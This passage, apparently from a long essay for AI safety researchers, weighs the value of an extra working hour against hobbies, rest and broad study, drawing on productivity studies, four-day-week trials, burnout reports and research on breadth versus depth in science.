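For some people, though, the next hour is worth far more than the average. In Norwegian universities in the 1980s, according to figures the student cites, the most productive fifth of tenured staff produced half of the research output, and the less productive half produced about 15%. If safety research is similarly uneven, and the average hour saves two expected lives, an hour from someone in the top fifth saves five and an hour from someone in the bottom half saves 0.6. The Norwegian study measured output rather than its effects, which are probably even more uneven. One commenter on *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* suspected that most safety researchers work on making products safe, which may have little to do with extinction. The writer replied that anyone who thinks only 200 of the 2,000 do worthwhile work can adjust the numbers.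 An hour from one of those 200 would then be worth ten times the average, and an hour from anyone else would be worth nothing.

Grantmaking may have even more leverage. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year between them. If 45 people working full time direct $300 million a year, each directs about $3,300 per hour of work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) describes philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions over the next several years and are waiting for advisers to find projects.

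The hour is worth the improvement in where the $3,300 goes, plus the value of spending money that would otherwise sit idle, because the money would usually go somewhere sensible anyway. The people making these claims may all be right, and they are the best placed to know about these jobs, but they are also trying to fill them. That last post is a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* comes from a member of the same organisation whose job is to fund the recruitment and training of new people. 80,000 Hours, which says that an hour of such recruitment may enable many hours of direct work, is a career advice organisation.

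Some hours are valuable because they get a person past a threshold. Organisations that can't spare anyone to train new staff look for people who can already work alone, so practice that gets a researcher to that level can be worth more than much longer practice that stops just short of it. The 60-hour posts Shlegeris described have a similar threshold in weekly hours. For someone close to either threshold, the average value of an hour is a poor guide to the value of the next one.

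### What human hours add when AI does research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so an hour of a researcher's time no longer adds what it did when Salamon wrote in 2022. The most direct evidence is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI models with human experts at designing experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn built eight new research tasks, such as training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. In each, a human or an AI model acted as the researcher, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so that good programming could not make up for bad ideas. Each researcher had five days in total, with up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind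 and Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for between 4 and 16 hours beforehand and didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

Experts and models were compared by how much computing they needed to reach a given score, so a model that needed 10 hours where an expert needed 20 was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing used, has improved more steadily and doubles about every 15 months.

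One could conclude that human research hours are losing their value. At $119 an hour, an expert's run can have involved at most 77 hours of paid time, so a whole run by the model costs less than $4 for each of those hours. A safety organisation with access to the model can replace an hour of an expert's experiment design at that price. An hour with such a cheap substitute is no longer worth anything close to two lives.

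But Jaffe and Sherburn assigned the problems, so they did not test the ability to pick one worth solving. Each task also came with a clear score. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Safety researchers seldom have a score that shows whether they have made a future system safer. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest humans first measured how much results varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

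Jaffe and Sherburn's test gives little evidence that human researchers are more original than AI models. They found no component that was wholly new to the literature in 540 of the models' official submissions, or in any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods and 20% tuned an existing one. A few days on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the test doesn't show who would do better with a year.

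This evidence suggests that people increasingly add value by choosing goals, checking results and persuading institutions to act on them. A safety project might take 100 hours of experimental design and 20 hours of these other tasks. If AI takes over the design, someone can finish six projects in the time that one used to take. The value of each hour rises less than sixfold, because the sixth-best question is worth less than the best one and companies may not adopt six times as many results. Persuading a company may become the slowest step, since faster experimental design does not give its managers more time to listen.

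People may not keep their advantage in choosing goals for long. Anthropic has built a test called TASTE, which is separate from TasteVal. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the test-taker has to pick the one that experienced safety researchers prefer. Human researchers agree with the answers about 77% of the time. *TASTE* reports that models do worse than people, but also that the human researchers beat chance only after discussing their ratings, which the models had no chance to do. If researchers can barely agree on which project is better until they confer, their lead over the models is hard to establish.

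Employers interviewed by MATS Research said that senior engineers already get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code that someone later has to rewrite. Within two to five years, these employers expect to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who can judge what to study and direct AI systems. Todd wants safety organisations to secure computing power and access to models in advance, so that they can use AI for safety work as soon as it is good enough. An extra hour spent getting that access, or getting a minister to read a proposal, is still hard to replace, so giving it up for a hobby loses much more than giving up an extra hour of designing experiments by hand.

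## Whether hobbies and rest make working hours more productive

The simplest argument for an evening with the motorcycle is that the person works better the next day. Someone who does 45 hours of direct work a week can give one of them to the hobby and get as much done if the other 44 become about 2.3% more productive. The gain can be smaller if the last hour of the week is worth little. Researchers have studied tired workers for more than a century, so there is plenty of evidence to compare with that figure, but much of it concerns people who make things that are easy to count, or measures how people feel instead of what they get done.

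### Tiredness, burnout and recovery

Burnout, unlike ordinary tiredness, doesn't go away after a free evening and a night's sleep. The World Health Organization describes it as a syndrome that results from chronic stress at work, with exhaustion, growing cynicism about the job and a loss of effectiveness. A hobby could therefore help in two ways, by restoring energy for the next day or by lowering the chance that burnout forces the person to stop working for months. The second benefit may be much larger, but nobody would notice it from day to day.

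Recovery is the return of energy and attention after work. Psychologists usually look at four experiences that may help with it: detachment (not thinking about work), relaxation, mastery (getting better at something) and control over one's own time. Television provides relaxation and some detachment. Repairing a motorcycle is less relaxing, but it can absorb a person enough to keep them from thinking about work, and it provides plenty of mastery.

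Someone who has debugged code for nine hours and then spends three more tracing an electrical fault on a hobby project may start the next day more tired than if they had gone to bed. Evidence that rest helps therefore doesn't necessarily show that a demanding hobby helps.

### Hours and output in the munitions factories

When the First World War began, the British government suspended its limits on working hours in munitions factories, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men. To find out whether such hours produced more shells, a government committee sent investigators, who took hours and output from factory records without the workers knowing. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed their figures.

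His main data are 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers in one large factory. About 100 women turned fuse bodies on lathes, 40 women milled screw threads, 56 men did heavier work on fuse bodies and 15 teenage boys bored caps. Their average weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each further hour added less than the one before, and total output peaked at about 63 hours.

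The table uses a simplified version of this curve, in which the output of an extra hour stays constant up to 49 hours a week and then falls steadily to zero at 63. An "ordinary hour" is the amount a worker produced in an hour during the shorter weeks.

| Hours worked in the week | Total output, in ordinary hours | Added by the last hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40.0 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 49.0 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 53.7 | 0.61 |
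| 60 | 55.7 | 0.25 |
| 63 | 56.0 | 0.04 |
| 70 | 54.3 | −0.46 |

These numbers support a break for someone who works 70 hours, but they weaken the case for a short week on grounds of rest. In a 40-hour week, the workers had nine more free hours than in a 49-hour week but produced no more per hour. Between 49 and 63 hours, rest made up for part of the work lost from cutting hours, and it made up for all of it only above 63.

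A whole day off raised output much more than a few scattered hours off. Pencavel found that, for the same total weekly hours, output was about 10% lower when people also worked on Sunday. People produced slightly more in six eight-hour days than in seven ten-hour days, despite working 22 fewer hours. Yitz, the commenter on Salamon's essay who keeps the Sabbath, often finds the Sabbath the most productive day of the week.

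The point at which people tire also depends on the job. A second set of data covers 43 women who cut the ends off rough shell forgings, some weighing about 140 pounds. Most worked close to 40 hours a week, though a few reached 60, and their output was roughly proportional to their hours across that range.

Pencavel warns that these figures may understate fatigue. People who fell ill from overwork were absent, leaving those who could stand long hours, and in wartime they may have pushed through tiredness that would have slowed them in peacetime. The hours also varied with holidays, shortages and military demand rather than by experiment. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) relates output to the hours and days that people worked in adjacent weeks, on the hypothesis that fatigue builds up when a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next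 one.

A more recent study, *Working Hours and Productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017), comes closer to an experiment because it followed call-centre agents in the Netherlands whose hours changed from week to week due to central scheduling. When an agent worked 1% more hours, output rose by about 0.9%. On that estimate, reduced fatigue makes up for about a tenth of the output lost by taking an hour off. Most of these agents worked part-time, so the result is weak evidence about a 60-hour week.

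Research differs from both jobs because a tired researcher can design the wrong experiment and spend the next fortnight running it, whereas a tired machinist makes fewer fuse bodies. This suggests that an extra hour of hard thinking starts to lose value well before the forty-ninth hour. On the other hand, researchers can leave routine tasks such as expenses claims for the late afternoon, which machinists couldn't, and some find the work absorbing enough to keep going. The munitions curve probably overstates the output from long hours of hard thinking and is about right for a researcher's routine tasks.

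Direct evidence on researchers is mostly anecdotal. Sébastien Larivée, another commenter on Salamon's essay, doubts that insight has much to do with hours worked. He cites the mathematician June Huh, who won a Fields Medal in 2022 and reportedly does about three hours of focused work a day. Huh's example shows that someone can do excellent research in a very short working day, but not what would happen if an ordinary researcher went from eight hours to three. Plenty of excellent scientists have also worked very long hours.

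### Trials of a shorter week

Recent trials of the four-day week involve more office workers and measure burnout. In the largest so far, Fan, Schor and colleagues surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries before and after six months on shorter hours at full pay (*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*). Hours fell by about five a week, according to HealthDay, and people whose hours fell further reported larger improvements in well-being.

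Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a 1-to-5 scale, while it barely changed among 285 employees at comparison companies. Fan had thought stress might rise if people rushed to fit the same work into less time, but told Scientific American in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* that this didn't happen.

The size of the drop in burnout is doubtful. The organisations had volunteered for the trial, and the employees knew its purpose and rated their own burnout. *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*, a review of the evidence by the company Soon, notes that the researchers themselves think the drop is probably overestimated. New Atlas points out that the comparison companies were all American and leaned towards non-profits and social services.

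Most other studies found effects in the same direction. In *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review of shorter hours at full pay, nine of the 11 studies that tested for effects on mental health found a significant improvement, as did seven of the 12 that looked at general health and well-being. None found significant harm. But the benefit can be narrow. In the 18-month study *Evaluation of a Reduced Work Schedule and Housing Authority Employee Wellbeing*, people who chose a reduced schedule reported less overload than their colleagues, but the differences in stress were too small to rule out chance.

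*Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* describes the usual aim of a four-day week as keeping 100% of performance in 80% of the hours, which means getting 25% more done in each hour. Achieving this wouldn't prove that rest makes up for the lost hours, because the organisations in the large trial reorganised their work before they cut hours. If a company drops a pointless weekly meeting, its staff can go home earlier without producing less, or stay and produce more. A safety researcher who wants to maximise output should drop the meeting and then decide separately what to do with the hour.

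The trials therefore give decent evidence that working fewer hours reduces burnout, at least for six months, but very little evidence that the free time made the remaining hours more productive.

### Hobbies after work

Studies of leisure are more relevant to the motorcycle example, but most are correlational. *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work* (Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah, 2017) combined 91 samples totalling about 38,000 employees. People who stopped thinking about work in their free time were less exhausted, slept better and did somewhat better at their main tasks, but were slightly less creative at work. Cause and effect could run either way, since it is easier to forget about a job that is going well. If detachment does reduce creativity, a researcher who switches off completely might become less creative.

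Experiments on short breaks show that feeling better is poor evidence of getting more done. *"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu et al., 2022) pooled studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. People felt more energetic and less tired afterwards, each by about a third of a standard deviation, but the average effect on performance was smaller and could have been due to chance. These results may not apply to hobbies, which are very different from ten-minute breaks.

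Eschleman and colleagues (2014), in *Benefiting from Creative Activity*, surveyed 341 employees and then 92 captains in the US Air Force. People who did more creative things in their free time reported more recovery. They also tended to be more creative at work and more helpful to colleagues. Co-workers and subordinates rated the captains' performance, which is better than asking people to rate themselves. But Eschleman and colleagues did not assign anyone to take up a creative hobby, so the hobbies may not have caused the better performance. An energetic, inventive captain might both paint at home and solve problems at work.

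Kelly and colleagues (2020) partly address this problem in *The relationship between leisure activities and psychological resources that support a sustainable career*. They surveyed 129 people with hobbies every month for seven months, so they could compare months when a person spent more time on the hobby with months when the same person spent less. They also asked how seriously people took the hobby and how similar it was to their job. The outcome they measured was self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do their job well.

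People's confidence rose when they spent more time than usual on a serious hobby that was unlike their job, or on a hobby that was like their job but that they took lightly. When the hobby was both serious and similar to the job, more time on it was associated with lower confidence. A plausible reason is that such a hobby uses the same abilities as the job, which then get no time to recover.

Working on a motorcycle engine is very different from reading papers and writing code, so someone who does those all day can take the hobby as seriously as they like. A large open-source programming project would be a worse choice because it is too similar to their work. Egyptology is harder to judge, because its subject has nothing to do with AI but studying it seriously means more hours of reading at a desk.

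Feeling more capable at work is different from getting more done. Comparing the same people across months removes fixed differences between them, such as talent, but when work is going well, a person may both feel more capable and have more energy left for a hobby. To find out how much a hobby adds to output, researchers would have to randomly assign people to start one now or in six months, then have outsiders judge their work without knowing who was in which group.

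### Ideas that come during breaks

*When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019) tested a common defence of leisure, that people's best ideas come when they are away from work, such as in the shower. Each day, professional writers and physicists reported their most creative idea and what they were doing when it came. About a fifth of the ideas came when people were neither working nor thinking about the problem. Participants rated these ideas no more creative or important than the ones they had while working, but the ideas were more likely to overcome an obstacle.

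Someone who sleeps eight hours a night and works 45 hours a week has 67 other waking hours. If a fifth of their best ideas come in those hours and the rest come at work, an hour of work yields about six times as many as an hour away from it. This comparison is rough, because some of the ideas counted as coming at work may have come to people who were off work but still thinking about the problem. If the true share outside work is two-fifths, an hour of work still yields about twice as many. Adding one more free hour to the 67 is unlikely to change much, except for someone whose free hours are so crowded that their mind never wanders.

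In laboratory experiments, people are more likely on average to solve a problem if they take a break from it and come back. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 studies that compared taking a break with working straight through. Breaks helped more when people had first worked on the problem for longer, and less when they spent the break on something mentally demanding. For some word puzzles, doing an easy task during the break worked better than resting.

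Cleaning parts or riding a familiar road should therefore be better for ideas than diagnosing an electrical fault. Diagnosis is so absorbing that it is the best part of motorcycle repair for keeping work out of mind, but it is probably the worst for helping someone think of a solution to a work problem. The experiments used breaks of minutes or hours on small puzzles, so their results may not apply to research problems that take months. If they do, they support alternating between hard work and easy tasks, which a person can do without working any less over the week.

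### Long weeks and burnout in AI

Some people in AI now work far more hours a week than the number at which the munitions workers' output peaked. In August 2026, TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* summarised BBC interviews with current and former staff. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that big development pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours most weeks there, and now works 50 to 60 at a startup when there is no such push.

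These accounts come from a few people and mostly describe building AI products rather than making them safer, so they don't show how many hours a typical safety researcher works. But anyone who works 90 hours a week for several weeks could probably take a good deal of time off and get as much done, unless their work is far less tiring than turning fuse bodies.

The strain has also affected people who test AI for danger, including staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines the most advanced models. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we creating a monster?"), a Korean newspaper article (이, 2026), cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that several of the institute's staff had taken leave or sought counselling because of their mental health. Four people familiar with the matter blamed the intense rounds of testing before new models come out and how fast the technology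 was spreading and improving.

Shorter hours would help with the first cause but do little about the second, because a tester who goes home at five can still lie awake worrying about what the model did that afternoon. An absorbing hobby might help this person more than the same hours of unfilled rest, although none of the studies above tested this on people who fear a catastrophe.

Ben Pace doubts that hours are the main problem. The people Pace thinks of who burned out in this field did so because of bad working conditions, such as heavy expectations with little power, management or resources, or promises of support and community that weren't kept. Salamon agreed, and had heard people excuse such conditions on the grounds that AI risk was an emergency and managers had no time to fix them. If Pace is right, telling people to take up a hobby can distract from fixing bad conditions, such as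 a manager who changes a researcher's project every fortnight.

The commenter james.lucassen compared the difficulty of stopping work when one should to the marshmallow test, in which a child who resists one sweet now gets two later. For someone who takes pride in self-discipline, the temptation is instead to stay late, which feels virtuous that night but does harm afterwards, so the willpower that normally protects them makes them overwork.

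### The case for risking burnout

Buck Shlegeris argued for trying a 60-hour week instead of a 35-hour one to clear a hiring bar, even at the risk of burning out permanently. More generally, he thought it plausible that the field *should* have high levels of burnout, though he stressed how unsure he was.

The argument's starting claim, that the extra hours help some people meet the hiring bar, is plausible, since on the munitions curve a 60-hour week produces about 59% more than a 35-hour week, even after fatigue. But another commenter, Nisan, thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to see whether you burn out. People can instead try several jobs and teams to find one where they can sustain those hours, or learn to get more done in each hour.

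The argument also works only if the job is worth much more than whatever else the person would do. If it is worth five times as much, and someone who burns out contributes nothing, the gamble is worth taking when the chance of lasting is above 20%. If the job is worth only one and a half times as much, the chance has to be above 67%. Salamon's points about the next candidate and about being useful elsewhere are reasons to lean towards the lower multiple. The calculation leaves out what burnout does to the person, who has reason to care about that even if the gamble is good for AI safety.

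Shlegeris also argued for accepting the risk because work done now may be worth far more than work done later, since many more people will join the field. Salamon answered that the supply of labour was growing, but not at a crazy rate, and that a young researcher who keeps learning could improve enough in two years to offset that growth. An organisation also wants veterans who already know how it works.

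Shlegeris's argument on this point looks stronger now than it did in 2022. The field has grown a lot since then, and AI systems have begun to take over parts of research. Both changes make it riskier to save one's effort for later. They also make it easier to replace someone who barely qualifies for a job, which lowers the value of that job.

Salamon disagreed most deeply about what the field needs from people. She thought the work was subtle and nobody yet understood the problem well, so the field needed people who would notice when a project had stopped making sense and change course even if they lost face. She expected more of this from people who average 35 hours a week than from people who average 60, partly because working the longer week often means giving up important personal goals without noticing. She offered no data for this. Her argument fits research better than the munitions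 curve does, but people who work 35 hours a week can also fail to notice that a project is pointless.

She was more open to long hours than her conclusion might suggest. She was happy for people to try 60 hours for a while, especially if the challenge appealed to them. She worried about people thinking that they won't matter after two years and may as well run themselves into the ground. She also feared that some people would get down to 35 hours by ceasing to feel that the work matters, which would make the work worse. So the two of them could agree on a trial with an end date and still disagree about how many people should carry on when they can feel themselves getting worse.

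### How much free time the evidence supports

The munitions curve already includes whatever the workers gained from ordinary time off. A hobby that takes the place of an hour's work therefore has to help a person's other work more than ordinary rest would. The extra benefit only has to match the output that the last hour would have added. For someone working 60 hours a week, this means improving the remaining work by about 0.5%. The figure is 1.1% at 55 hours and 2.3% at 45. Above 63 hours, working less raises output even if the person does nothing with the time.

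No study described here measures that extra effect. The correlations for creative hobbies are compatible with a benefit well above 2.3%, but also with none. The available estimates are for time off in general. Time off made up for none of the lost work among munitions workers who worked less than 49 hours a week, and for about a tenth of it in the Dutch call centre.

The evidence for a weekly day off is much stronger. Judging by the munitions data, someone who works eight hours a day, seven days a week, could drop the seventh day and lose almost no output. That would free a whole day for the motorcycle, which is long enough to take an engine apart.

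Avoiding burnout can justify more rest than this, depending on how much longer hours raise the risk. Going from 50 hours to 60 adds about 11% to output on the munitions curve. If a person who burns out loses six months of work, the longer week increases total output only if it raises their yearly chance of burning out by less than about 20 percentage points. If they leave the field with five useful years left, the limit is about two percentage points. Without burnout rates for safety workers at different hours, nobody can say whether a 60-hour week stays within either limit.

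Recovery alone is therefore a good reason for someone who works 60 or 70 hours with no day off to take up a hobby, and they would lose little output by doing so. Someone who works 40 hours, sleeps well and already has free weekends would need to get at least 2.6% more done in their remaining working hours for each further hour they give to the motorcycle. Rest is unlikely to provide that gain, so the hour can be worth more than direct work only through what the person learns, whom they meet or what they decide to work on.

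## Whether broad study leads to better research

Studying Egyptology might help an AI safety researcher in three ways. It might give them a fact or method to use in their research, make them better at thinking in general, or give them a combination of skills that hardly anyone else in the field has. People who defend broad interests often don't distinguish between these benefits, although the evidence for each is very different.

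### What could carry over from Egypt

Suppose someone reads about Egypt in the evenings and works by day on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. They know that Jean-François Champollion deciphered hieroglyphs with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which has the same decree in Egyptian and Greek. This might give them the idea of starting from the parts of a model they already understand and working outwards. The idea is sensible, but their colleagues have probably had it without reading about Egypt, so the reading adds almost nothing to the research.

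The hobby helps in this way only if it supplies something that the colleagues lack and would not soon have found. The earlier illustration, in which a really good idea was worth 500 ordinary hours of work, gives a rough standard. If it takes 200 hours to learn enough Egyptology to have such ideas, the person breaks even when those hours have a 40% chance of producing one. If the person's work in those hours would have been worth only half the average, a 20% chance is enough. Both figures seem high for Egyptology.

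Someone who wanted useful methods would also choose other subjects over Egyptology, such as statistics, neuroscience or the history of arms control. Because they chose those subjects for their effect on AI risk, the reading would count as direct work or career capital. A defender of Egyptology can reply that nobody knows in advance which subject will help, and that the first safety researcher to know Egyptian history may well add something that the hundredth to know game theory does not. That is a decent argument for a community whose members know different things, but each member still has only a small chance of picking the subject that turns out to matter.

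### Whether study improves thinking in general

Psychologists call it "far transfer" when practice at one task makes a person better at a very different one. If far transfer were strong, the choice of subject would hardly matter, and learning to read hieroglyphs would improve someone's thinking about AI.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, pools many experiments on whether chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, improve other skills. People who had the training often did somewhat better afterwards on tests of reasoning or school subjects than people who had none, but the gains were smaller in better-designed experiments. Little or no difference remained when the comparison group spent the same time on another new activity, which gave both groups the same attention and novelty.

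Many participants in these experiments were children, and the training usually lasted weeks or months, so ten years of serious scholarship might still change how somebody reasons. But the fact that good reasoners often have serious hobbies isn't enough evidence that it does, because the ability may have come first.

In *Bright People Know More About Wine*, Krolo and Bates (2026) gave 525 people a test of wine knowledge and a short intelligence test. People who were one standard deviation higher in intelligence tended to score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on wine knowledge, and this held after Krolo and Bates adjusted for jobs that involve wine. Intelligent people seem to pick up specialised knowledge of many kinds, even when nobody rewards them for it. A brilliant researcher may therefore know a lot about Egypt because of their intelligence, and might have been just as brilliant without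 studying it.

*Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (Mosing, Madison and colleagues, 2014) offers a stricter test, using 10,500 Swedish twins. People who had practised music more were better at telling rhythms, melodies and pitches apart, but in pairs of identical twins where one had practised more, that twin was no better. The tests measured hearing, so practice may well help people play an instrument. But if years of musical practice do not even improve a person's ear, it would be surprising if they improved that person's research on AI.

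### Unusual combinations

The case for unusual combinations is better, at least for published papers. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi and colleagues looked at which journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers. Papers that relied mostly on very conventional pairings but also had a few very unusual ones were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited.

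This is encouraging for someone with an odd hobby, but only if they also know their own field thoroughly, because most of the material in the successful papers is conventional. Someone else can also supply the unusual part. Uzzi and colleagues found that teams were 37.7% more likely than lone authors to add unusual pairings to familiar material. A safety researcher who needs to know how Egyptian scribes kept records can ask an Egyptologist to join the project, which takes much less time than learning Egyptology.

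### The histories of top performers

Studies of famous scientists seem to support broad interests more directly, because some count the scientists' hobbies. The largest review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), brings together 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, classical music, chess and other professions to find what distinguishes the very best from those just below them.

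One dataset covers 45 German Nobel laureates and 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates had more experience of other disciplines and professions than the other winners. They were also less likely to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to get their first full professorship. Root-Bernstein and colleagues compared 510 Nobel laureates in the sciences with 2,900 members or prizewinners of the Royal Society and the American National Academy of Sciences. The laureates were more active outside science, including in art, music and crafts, and had two such pursuits on average.

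Güllich and colleagues found a pooled difference of 0.58 standard deviations for science. If breadth follows a bell curve, the average laureate had wider experience than about 72% of the scientists in the comparison group. The differences were similar in athletics (0.51) and music (0.39). World-class athletes had typically played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Among 911 operas by 59 famous composers, those that did better tended to come from composers who had already written more works across all genres but fewer operas of the same genre.

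The review offers three possible explanations. People who try several subjects may be more likely to find one that suits them. Varied learning may make them better at learning later. They may also be less likely to burn out or to get stuck in a subject they no longer enjoy.

Only the explanation about learning would give a working safety researcher a reason to study Egypt as a way to do better research in their present job. Finding a suitable subject matters most before someone has settled on a career, unless the hobby turns into a new project. Protection from burnout is a form of recovery. The idea that varied study makes people better learners assumes that learning transfers between subjects, but the experiments Sala and Gobet pooled give little reason to expect much transfer when the subjects are far apart.

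### How selection can reverse a result

A more basic problem is that the review compares extremely successful people with each other. This can give the opposite of the right answer, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical group of 20,000 researchers, half are deep, meaning they have spent nearly all their time on one subject, and half are broad. Each half includes 100 people with rare talent. In this example, depth helps everyone. Of the 9,900 deep researchers with ordinary talent, 350 win a national award, while no broad researcher with ordinary talent does. Among those with rare talent, 50 deep and 40 broad researchers win a national award, and another 20 deep and 10 broad researchers win the top prize.

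| | Deep researchers | Broad researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| National award only | 400 | 40 |
| Top prize | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of the top prize, among everyone | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of the top prize, among all prizewinners | 4.8% | 20% |

In this example, deep researchers in the whole population are twice as likely as broad ones to win the top prize, so choosing breadth at the start halves a person's chance. Among the 470 prizewinners, however, the broad researchers are four times as likely to hold the top prize. They make up a third of the top winners but only 9% of the national winners. Someone who studied only the prizewinners could therefore conclude, wrongly, that breadth takes people from very good to the best.

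The reversal happens because the sample leaves out all the broad researchers who won nothing. A deep researcher can get into the sample with ordinary talent, but a broad one needs rare talent, and researchers with rare talent also win top prizes. Statisticians call this collider bias. Healthcare Economist's *what is collider bias* (2022) describes its usual form, in which A and B both affect C, and an analysis that holds C fixed can create a false negative relation between A and B. In the example, A is depth, B is talent and C is winning a prize.

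Michel Nivard has made this objection to Güllich and colleagues. In a passage quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, he argues that early and adult performance can be positively related in the population but negatively related among elite performers, as "the mechanical consequence of selection". Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raises the same concern, noting that short basketball players seem to do pretty well in the NBA. Short players get into the NBA only if they are extraordinary in some other way, so their success there doesn't show that being short helps.

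*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, tests the idea with simulations and with data on chess players and athletes over time. Both show that selection alone can make a helpful factor look weaker, or even harmful, among the best. The size of the distortion depends heavily on who stays in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

Güllich and colleagues consider two other statistical explanations, restriction of range and regression to the mean. Restriction of range occurs when top performers differ too little from one another to show a relation that exists in the population. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes how this may have led some psychologists to conclude that cognitive ability plays no part in expertise. Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme at a second measurement. Güllich and colleagues reject both because neither would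 explain why early and peak performance are *negatively* related among the best adults. Their answer to those two explanations is reasonable, but it doesn't address Nivard's objection, because collider bias can produce such a reversal. They do not appear to have replied to Nivard or to the preprint.

The review's finding that nearly 90% of international-level junior and senior athletes are different people is also weaker evidence against early focus than it looks. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes reach an international junior championship. The review's percentages imply that about 180 of the 1,000 later compete internationally as adults, as do about 460 of the other 99,000. Most adult stars were therefore not junior stars, but junior stars were nearly 40 times as likely as the others to become adult stars. *Why the tails come apart* discusses a related pattern, that the people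 with the best results are often not those who score highest on whatever predicts the results.

Breadth may still help future Nobel laureates, but given the collider objection, the data could look this way even if breadth did nothing or did harm. To find out, researchers would have to spend decades following everyone who enters a field, including those who win nothing. Biographers may also have recorded the hobbies of laureates more carefully than those of other scientists, which would exaggerate the difference.

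The review's findings on people below the elite level are more relevant to most people who work on AI risk. Among adults in this group, varied practice has a negligible relation to performance, and among young people the relation is negative. Much of this evidence comes from sport. *Early sport specialization and youth athlete health* concludes that existing studies neither show a general advantage from specialising early nor prove that playing several sports is better.

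### The case for depth

Studies of ordinary published research avoid part of this problem because they include papers that hardly anyone cites. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved from their previous work by comparing the journals cited in each of 25.8 million papers with those cited in its author's earlier papers. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. Patents showed the same pattern.

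Part of the penalty for changing discipline may come from how people in the new field treat outsiders. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty even among doctoral applicants, who have little reputation or professional network to lose. There is suggestive evidence that the penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who had published in the new discipline. Worse treatment in admissions probably isn't the whole explanation, since admitted students who had changed discipline were also less likely to graduate. They were no more likely than others to produce exceptional work, so rare successes did not make up for the failures.

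*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured depth and breadth separately, which matters because a person can have both. Depth was how much a researcher had recently published in the subfield of a given paper. Breadth was how far apart the topics of their recent work were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two topics were 1/3 apart if they were in the same subfield, 2/3 if they were in different subfields of the same field, and 1 if they were in different fields.

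They then looked at citations to papers by 959 researchers in six fields, from medicine to the arts. They scored each paper by comparing its citations with the average for its subfield, year and type, so a score of 1 is average. An increase of one standard deviation in depth was associated with an 8.2% increase in the score plus 1, equivalent to a paper scoring about 1.16 instead of 1. The same increase in breadth was associated with a 1.8% increase in the score plus 1, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 8.8%. The table gives the typical citation score their model predicts for researchers at the lower and upper quartiles.

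| | Little depth | Much depth |
|---|---|---|
| Little breadth | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Much breadth | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Researchers with both breadth and depth did best, but depth accounts for most of the difference. Those with much depth scored about 40% higher than those with little, whether or not they were broad. The gain from breadth was about 7 or 8%, which could easily be due to chance. Nee and colleagues also found no sign that breadth is more valuable for people with more depth, which would have supported the case for experts studying Egyptology.

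These results can't settle whether a single hour is better spent on broad study or direct work. If we treat citations as output, a researcher who gives one hour of a 45-hour week to broad study needs a 2.3% gain to make up for the lost hour. If doing this for some years raised their breadth by a standard deviation, the gain could be well above 2.3%, but the interval for breadth also includes losses. The figures also don't show how many hours it takes to gain a standard deviation of either quality.

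### Experience and specialisation

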